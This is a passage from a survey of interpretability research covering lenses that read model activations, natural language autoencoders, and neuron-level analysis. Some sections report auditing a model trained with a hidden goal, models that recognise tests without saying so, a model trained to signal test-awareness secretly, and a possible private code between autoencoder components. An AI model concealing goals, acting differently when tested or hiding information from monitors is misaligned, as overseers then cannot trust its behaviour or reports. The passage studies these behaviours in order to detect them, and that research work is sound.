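Sparse training changes the network itself, and researchers then search it for circuits, so it is not a variant of dictionary learning. Rumelhart and colleagues had the same idea in 1986, when they shrank the weights of their family-tree network to make them readable. Sparse training resembles transcoders more when the sparse model stands in for an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer, so that a change in the sparse model carries over to the ordinary one. They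 describe these results as preliminary.

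## Turning activations into words

Dictionary entries and weight components have no names, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for. A language model's final table of weights turns activations into scores for words. Since 2020 researchers have applied this table to activations from the middle of a model, and more recently they have trained other language models to describe activations in sentences.

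### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2. It takes the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ, skips all later layers and computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W_U is the final table of weights, and softmax turns the scores ("logits") into probabilities. The result is a ranking of every token. This can work because much of what the residual stream holds in a middle layer is still there at the end.

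*U-Space* (2026) points out that the logit lens treats the skipped layers as if they changed nothing. That is roughly true near the output, but in earlier layers a concept may lie along a different direction. The software documentation for *Tuned Lens* explains that representations can be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. For example, if W_U maps the direction (1, 0) to "Mars" and (0, 1) to "red", but an early layer stores "Mars" along (0, 1), the logit lens outputs "red" for that layer.

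*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) added a translator for each layer, which replaces h_ℓ with A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ before the final step. Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

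Predicting the output is a questionable goal if you want to know what a model computes along the way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried both lenses on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red", using "Mars" as an intermediate step. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, which crowded out "Mars". The logit lens found "Mars", but before the 58% mark it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

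### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published their alternative in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one number in a middle layer changes slightly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might output later, as well as the next word. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to how one text uses a concept. Averaging over just ten prompts already gave better results than the other two lenses.

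An invented example shows why gradients and a fitted map can disagree. Let m be the strength of "Mars" in a middle layer, and suppose m is 2 on one prompt in 100 and 0 on the rest. Later layers pass m on unchanged and also compute "red" as ReLU(3m − 3). A map fitted to these data learns that "red" equals 1.5m, which is right on every prompt. The gradient of "red" with respect to m is 3 when m is 2, but 0 otherwise, so its average is only 0.03. When m is 2, the two methods give:

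| Word | Fitted map | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| "Mars" | 2 | 2 |
| "red" | 3 | 0.06 |

The fitted map ranks the conclusion first, while the average gradient ranks the layer's own contents first. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, explains the J-lens's advantage in much the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the step most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

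### Report, control and silent reasoning

Most of the experiments swap one word's direction for another's. In one, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's output. When they removed the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction and added an equally large component along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

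The researchers also tested whether swapping any direction that carries a concept would change the model's answer as often as swapping J-lens directions. They split the model's average activation for a concept into a part that a few J-lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the J-lens directions.

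To test whether the model could control its activations, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence as asked, and "orange" was the lens's top word in several layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

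The swaps also change the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Other computations were unaffected by such swaps. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model named the language of a Spanish passage as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

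Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the "global workspace" in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes consciously accessible once the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Does the effect simply follow from training?

Part of the result follows from how the lens works. It selects directions that make a word more likely, so changing them should change what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Training may explain much of the rest. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* suggests that many parts of a model have to use the same direction for a concept such as "basketball", and that it hardly matters which one they use. Some of those parts help output the word, so training keeps pushing the shared direction towards the one that the unembedding matrix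 W_U converts into the word, while pushes in other directions cancel out. If this is right, we should expect any network trained to produce words to develop a word-like internal format, and the comparison with the brain adds little to the explanation.

The reviewer still accepts the main finding that models keep intermediate results in a shared format, which the lens can partly decode. Neither the lens's definition nor the training story guarantees that replacing "spider" with "ant" will produce a 6.

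Replications have been mixed. The reviewer's team used a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reproduced the results on prompts in other languages and on misspelled words, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, possibly because the questions were too easy. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the effect depends on a model's size.

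The lens also has limits that better averaging would not remove. It can label a concept only if a single token names it, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how they are related.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of a model, the J-lens mostly returns noise. Either those layers hold nothing that words could express, or errors build up as the gradient passes back through so many layers. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, tested the second possibility by changing the backward pass to follow layerwise relevance propagation, the 2015 technique for scoring pixels. They used three rules:

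- **Rescaling steps:** treat the number the model divides by as a constant.
- **Activation functions:** split the function into its input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant.
- **Products of two signals:** give each signal half the credit. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient credits both with 6, or 12 in total. Halving gives 3 each, which adds up correctly.

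The R-lens leaves the model's output unchanged and adds negligible computation. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 after the word "sushi", while the J-lens found it at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never found it. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Deleting the R-lens's directions also reduced accuracy more than deleting the J-lens's on nearly all models, so the early readings are not just word associations that the model doesn't use. But the gain may depend on the task, since *U-Space*, which uses these lenses to study uncertainty, found no improvement in early layers.

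In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It addresses another source of noise, which is that the J-lens gives every position in the sample texts equal weight even though some have very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present the work as preliminary. The J++ lens still uses one table of numbers per layer, so reading an activation takes a single multiplication.

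### Answers in sentences

A ranked list cannot express "the user is probably a Russian speaker who is pretending not to be", so several groups have used language models to describe activations in free text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) traces the development. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) needs no training. It copies an activation into a second prompt, in place of a placeholder word, and lets the model continue. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about activations. They took the activations from texts they knew, such as a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), so they could check the answers.

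In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues extended this training with a task in which the model reconstructs the text around an activation. The result is an activation oracle, a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. A researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's first layer and asks, for example, whether the original model represents its situation as a test or as real use.

All the trained versions need examples with known answers. Researchers can check whether an oracle has recovered a system prompt, but they have no known answer to compare against when it describes a belief that the model never put into words. To describe such beliefs, an oracle has to generalise from questions whose answers are known.

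### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid the answer key by asking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two copies of the model under study. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the original model on ordinary text and store an activation h from one layer, about two thirds of the way through, scaled to length 1.
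2. Give h to the verbaliser, in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The verbaliser writes a description z.
3. Give z alone to the reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from. A learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.
4. Reward the verbaliser with r = −‖h − ĥ‖², and adjust the reconstructor to make the same error smaller.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). A description that leads to the estimate (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of −0.08, and one that leads to (1, 0) gets −0.8. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions like the first, without using any labels for what the activation means.

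The verbaliser writes nonsense if it starts from scratch, because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This training alone explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60 to 80%, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point kept the text readable.

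An editing experiment gives some evidence that the NLA's descriptions reflect what the model uses. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

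In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the NLA's descriptions well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

### A hidden motive and an unspoken suspicion

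Anthropic's auditing benchmark reuses the 2025 exercise in which investigators looked for a secretly trained goal. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, has dozens of odd habits that stem from this goal, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no training data identified the goal in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs clearly help, but an auditor who fails at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model has no hidden goal.

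The same tool suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognises tests without mentioning it. UK AI Security Institute results, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), had already given reason to suspect this. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

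Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Descriptions referred to being tested in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

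Measured awareness was higher in tests than in real use, which a constant rate of false alarms is unlikely to explain. It also fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. But the verbaliser is itself a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might recognise a benchmark from the content of the activation even if the original model had not. More realistic prompts would lower the score in that case too.

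### When a fluent description is wrong

NLA descriptions can include false details about the text the model was given. One description of the couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which aren't in the prompt. Another, of a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common, and training did not make them rarer. Readers can catch them by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's suspicions this way.

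The reward doesn't prevent this, because a description can lead to a good reconstruction for the wrong reasons. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code, in which word order or phrasing carries information that people can't see. To test for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the descriptions' points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code.

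A harder problem is that a description may only restate what the model has read. The reconstructor is a copy of the model, so it will produce similar activations when it reads a good summary of the same text. This is presumably why training on summaries already explained 30 to 40% of the variance. A description could therefore score well by getting the topic right and still include a false sentence about the model's beliefs.

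The researchers found three partial checks on whether a claim is true. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to judge individual claims. All three checks were found using claims about the text, and nobody has shown that they work equally well for claims about beliefs.

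Researchers can also compare the NLA with a different method. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the J-lens pointed to "fictional" and "simulation". This score separated the positions that an NLA had marked as test-aware from others with an AUC of 0.853. They also gave an automated auditor 18 claims to check in six transcripts. The auditor did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA on four transcripts and worse with it on two, although the answer key came from the NLA study. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* regards such agreement as modest support, since both methods rely on how the model represents words.

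The J-lens takes less compute than an NLA, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring of models during training.

In November 2026 Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. The symbol gave them something closer to a known answer against which to check methods for reading activations. Telling the model that it was being tested raised the symbol's frequency in ordinary chats from 14.8% to 62.1%, which suggests that the symbol tracks the idea of a test. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, and activation oracles. No method did so reliably, and the methods did not consistently beat chance.

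The comparison did not include NLAs, and it used only methods built on the original model, before the training that added the symbol. The symbol also mostly marks exam-like questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, even though the original model had voiced suspicion of a test in 14% of its HarmBench answers. The experiment therefore tests recognition of exams more than suspicion of safety tests. Exam questions should be the easier case because their cues are so obvious.

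## The return to single neurons in 2026

While some researchers were training models to put activations into words, others went back to single neurons, which much of the field had abandoned. Anthropic (2023) had written that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and studied dictionary entries instead. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in MLP layers describe a model's computation about as sparsely as dictionary entries do. They then used gradients to trace circuits from neuron to neuron.

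The idea reached a much wider audience on 15 October, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay. The essay drew attention partly because Cammarata had helped find the evidence it rejects. Cammarata presents the idea as an informal working hypothesis.

### Two famous examples reinterpreted

The argument depends on separating the observation that some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs from superposition, which is only one possible explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that features may not line up with neurons, that the network may represent features nonlinearly, or that it may build representations out of parts without having separate features at all. Cammarata adds a simpler possibility, that the inputs are related and researchers missed the relation.

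The best-known polysemantic neuron is the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, it responds to a single feature, and V shapes on other objects should activate it too. That prediction is worth testing, because people looking for a common theme can find one in almost any set of pictures.

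The second example is the circuit linking cars and dogs, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. The toy model of superposition has such a recovery step, and sharing neurons would be pointless without one. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers "car" from the combination, and considers the circuit an ordinary case of later neurons building on earlier ones. The two published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

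Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed hopeless to interpret, using later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. This made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Cammarata blames the earlier difficulty on faults in the original architecture that overloaded the later layers, and on weak tools that made the problem look even worse.

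Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This tests superposition better than re-examining old examples, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine more unrelated concepts in each one. Instead, neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars.

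These results show that an image classifier can work without tangled neurons, though what counted as "easily interpretable" was Cammarata's own judgement. They don't show that neurons are a good basis for explaining every older network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so its architecture may partly explain this result too.

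### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is called recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and gains others during training, each related to one it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

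Concepts share a neuron under superposition because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of them is almost no help in finding the others. Under recursive generalization, they share it because each grew out of another, and a researcher who knows one concept therefore has a good idea where to look for the rest.

The idea's weakness is that a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, so the best evidence for it comes from watching neurons during training rather than explaining them afterwards. Cammarata has done this and reports finding the pattern everywhere. In a retrained InceptionV1 with the original, flawed architecture, even the least readable neurons were growing into neighbouring concepts.

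A neuron with offshoots can still mislead someone who uses it as a monitor. If the "iy" neuron is active, the text may contain those two letters or may be about home repairs.

### Counting the jobs of a neuron

In many current language models, including the Qwen models that Goodfire studied, a neuron compares its input with two patterns instead of one. The first comparison gives a number called the gate, and the second a number called "up". The activation is

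a = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

With a gate of 3 and an "up" of −2, SiLU gives about 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × (−2) ≈ −5.7. With a gate of −5, SiLU gives about −0.03, so the activation is close to zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, *w*, by its activation, *a*, and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as the neuron's two "poles".

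In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata warns against taking the numbers too literally, because they depend on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, and whether those are the same job is a matter of taste. Often when the neuron seemed to be doing an unrelated job, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

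### Removing neurons and predicting them

The companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of these judgements with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The paper tested three ways neurons could have proved unusable.

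First, the model might depend on many weak activations that nobody could interpret. To test this, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9%. As with GPT-4's dictionary, even a small loss of accuracy can correspond to a lot of training compute.

Second, a neuron's strong activations might have too many causes for a short description to cover. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drove each activation and which later parts used it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

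Third, the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Activations predicted from the description, token by token, undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
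- **Writing.** From the description, a model wrote texts that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the activation maximisation of 2009 in a new form, with sentences in place of pixels.

Simulation is the most convincing of the three, because it weights errors by how much they affect the model. Detection is easier than it sounds, because a description such as "text about Colorado" is enough to tell a passage about Denver from random text, even if the neuron also responds to Utah.

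The results of all three tests also depend on the texts researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the important test is unfamiliar input, because interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour. Suggested inputs include patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get round safety training. An explanation should also reveal more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. A rare mode like the one for tornadoes has little effect on an average score, but rare behaviour is often what a safety researcher wants to find.

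### What neurons write

Most earlier work labelled a neuron by the inputs that excite it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what a neuron adds to the model's output. They read each neuron's fixed list w with the Jacobian lens, then checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellows programme.

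One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both on a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. An automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which answers the worry that every layer uses its own format. However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though those neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

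The 1% figure depends on the lens, which can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, so it may reveal little about a neuron that contributes to something as abstract as a suspicion of being tested.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them with descriptions, example texts and the lens, without any training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionary entries had similarly done worse than probes. Neurons did better at steering, where they roughly matched trained methods.

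Single neurons may be most useful for comparing a model before and after further training, because both versions have the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

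### More neurons for each token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use the whole MLP layer for every token:

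| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families, in Gemma 3 from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9), and a full account of a single prediction gets much longer. Some of the increase may come from the test, which allows loss to rise by 2.9%. Larger models start with a lower loss, so the same percentage leaves them less room for error in absolute terms.

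The study also qualifies the original result. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that the model uses for every token. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

The router may also explain part of the tidiness. Neurons in experts respond to few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

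None of this contradicts the 90% estimate, which concerns what neurons mean, not how many a model needs. But the number needed does affect what one can do with the labels. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma had a perfect description, explaining one token would still involve about 286,000 neurons.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Cammarata's examples concern neurons, and superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons of MLP layers. This applies to models that use nearly all their capacity, since a model with room to spare has no reason to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

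1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression far more. (Every layer reads from it and writes to it, whereas an MLP layer's neurons belong to that layer alone.)
3. Correcting the errors that interference causes would probably cost more than it gained.
4. When Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model's weights into components, they found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. Superposition among the neurons should have produced more.

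The fourth reason is the most direct evidence, but it comes from one model with 67 million parameters.

This view fits most of the results with neurons, and it suggests that the next difficulty is interpreting the weights between them. Cammarata wants to read circuits from these weights, but in a transformer the connections run through the residual stream, which many components share. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a weight between two components can therefore be large even if they never work together, or if the connection does harm. They call these interference weights and argue that even a perfect list of features would not remove them. Their paper, which appeared in August, still treats neurons as polysemantic, but the problem would remain if every neuron had a single clear meaning.

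### The critics

The essay did not convince three well-known researchers, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objects that the essay gives outsiders a false impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

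Potts's objection is somewhat weaker since Tigges and colleagues published measurements in November, but Hilton's is harder to answer. The figures of less than 0.01% and 90% can both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata concedes much of this, saying that some readers have taken the claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

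### Why 1.7% and 90% are hard to compare

Cammarata contrasts the new estimate with two results from 2023. In Anthropic's one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI's automated project counted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. The contrast does not mean that neurons became about fifty times more readable in three years.

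GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and, unlike the Qwen models, has no gated neurons. The retrained InceptionV1 shows that architecture alone can make a large difference, at least in an image classifier. Size is a less likely explanation, because in 2023 the scores got worse as language models got larger.

The tools for explaining neurons have also improved. In 2023, GPT-4 worked only from example texts and explained neurons less well than people did. Agents in 2026 can run experiments and trace how a neuron's output affects later parts of the model. Some of the neurons that GPT-4 explained poorly may have been interpretable with better tools.

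The standards also differ. The 2023 method required one description to predict all of a neuron's activations, token by token. The 2026 estimate is the share of poles that have one main job, allowing for related offshoots, and it depends mostly on strong activations. Counting poles instead of neurons can change the result by itself. Suppose a neuron is positive on French text and negative on computer code. The neuron has two unrelated jobs, but each pole has only one. If every neuron in a model were like this, 0% of neurons and 100% of poles would have a single job. The 95% that Tigges and colleagues report for detection is the accuracy of predictions, not a share of neurons.

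Applying the same tools and threshold to GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B would show how much of the change is due to the models. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

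## What caused each change of method

Researchers may have returned to studying single neurons because of better tools, different models or looser standards. Earlier changes of method have competing explanations too. The changes reflect something learned about neural networks if researchers dropped methods because the methods failed tests, but they may be partly fashion if researchers followed a prominent laboratory or the available grants.

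### Six changes and six possible causes

In the table below, "strong" means there is direct evidence that the cause mattered, such as a stated reason or a borrowed technique. "Weak" means the cause fits the timing but may be incidental, and a dash means no good evidence for the cause. These ratings are judgements, and a few could reasonably be different.

| Change | Failed check | New kind of model | Imported idea | Cheaper computing or automation | Practical demand | Community and funding |
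|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input scores to circuits, about 2020 | Strong | Weak | Weak | – | – | – |
| Probes to interventions, about 2020 | Strong | – | Strong | – | – | Weak |
| Neurons to dictionaries, 2022–2023 | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Dictionaries to decomposed computations, 2024–2026 | Strong | – | Weak | – | – | Weak |
| Dictionaries to text decoders, 2024–2026 | Weak | Strong | – | Strong | Weak | – |
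| Dictionaries to single neurons, 2026 | Strong | Weak | – | Strong | – | Weak |

The next table gives the evidence for each mark, in the same order, and the best alternative explanation.

| Change | Evidence | Strongest rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Input scores to circuits | Saliency maps had failed checks since 2018. Large pretrained models later raised questions that maps could not answer. The neuron tools came from neuroscience but were already a decade old. | The questions changed, so maps would have lost ground even if they had passed every check. |
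| Probes to interventions | Probes did not show what a network uses. Mediation analysis came from statistics. A growing safety community later spread activation patching. | The new community would have preferred interventions anyway. |
| Neurons to dictionaries | Many neurons looked polysemantic. Attention had moved from image models to transformers. Sparse coding came from neuroscience. GPT-4 could label entries in bulk. Safety researchers hoped to find deception. Anthropic's results drew many followers. | Better tools would have made neurons readable, and Anthropic's example counted for more than the evidence. |
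| Dictionaries to decomposed computations | Dictionaries hid how features interact, and their features kept splitting. Parameter decomposition borrows the idea of the shortest description from information theory. Free software spread transcoders. | Researchers applied the same operation to a new object, so little changed. |
| Dictionaries to text decoders | Dictionary labels were often poor. A decoder needs a model that can write, and natural language autoencoders also learn from summaries by another model. Auditors wanted to know whether models recognise tests. | Someone would have built decoders however well dictionaries worked. |
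| Dictionaries to single neurons | Neurons described computations about as sparsely as dictionary entries did. Newer designs may have clearer neurons. AI agents can run experiments on each one. A well-known researcher's essay drew attention. | The old verdict was right about the old models. |

Failed checks are marked as strong in five of the six rows. This probably overstates their importance, because researchers usually introduce a new method by listing the faults of the old one. A failed check was also not enough by itself, since researchers seem to abandon a flawed method only once they have another to use. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues described neurons that seemed to mix concepts, and sparse coding had existed since 1996, but dictionaries became popular only in 2023.

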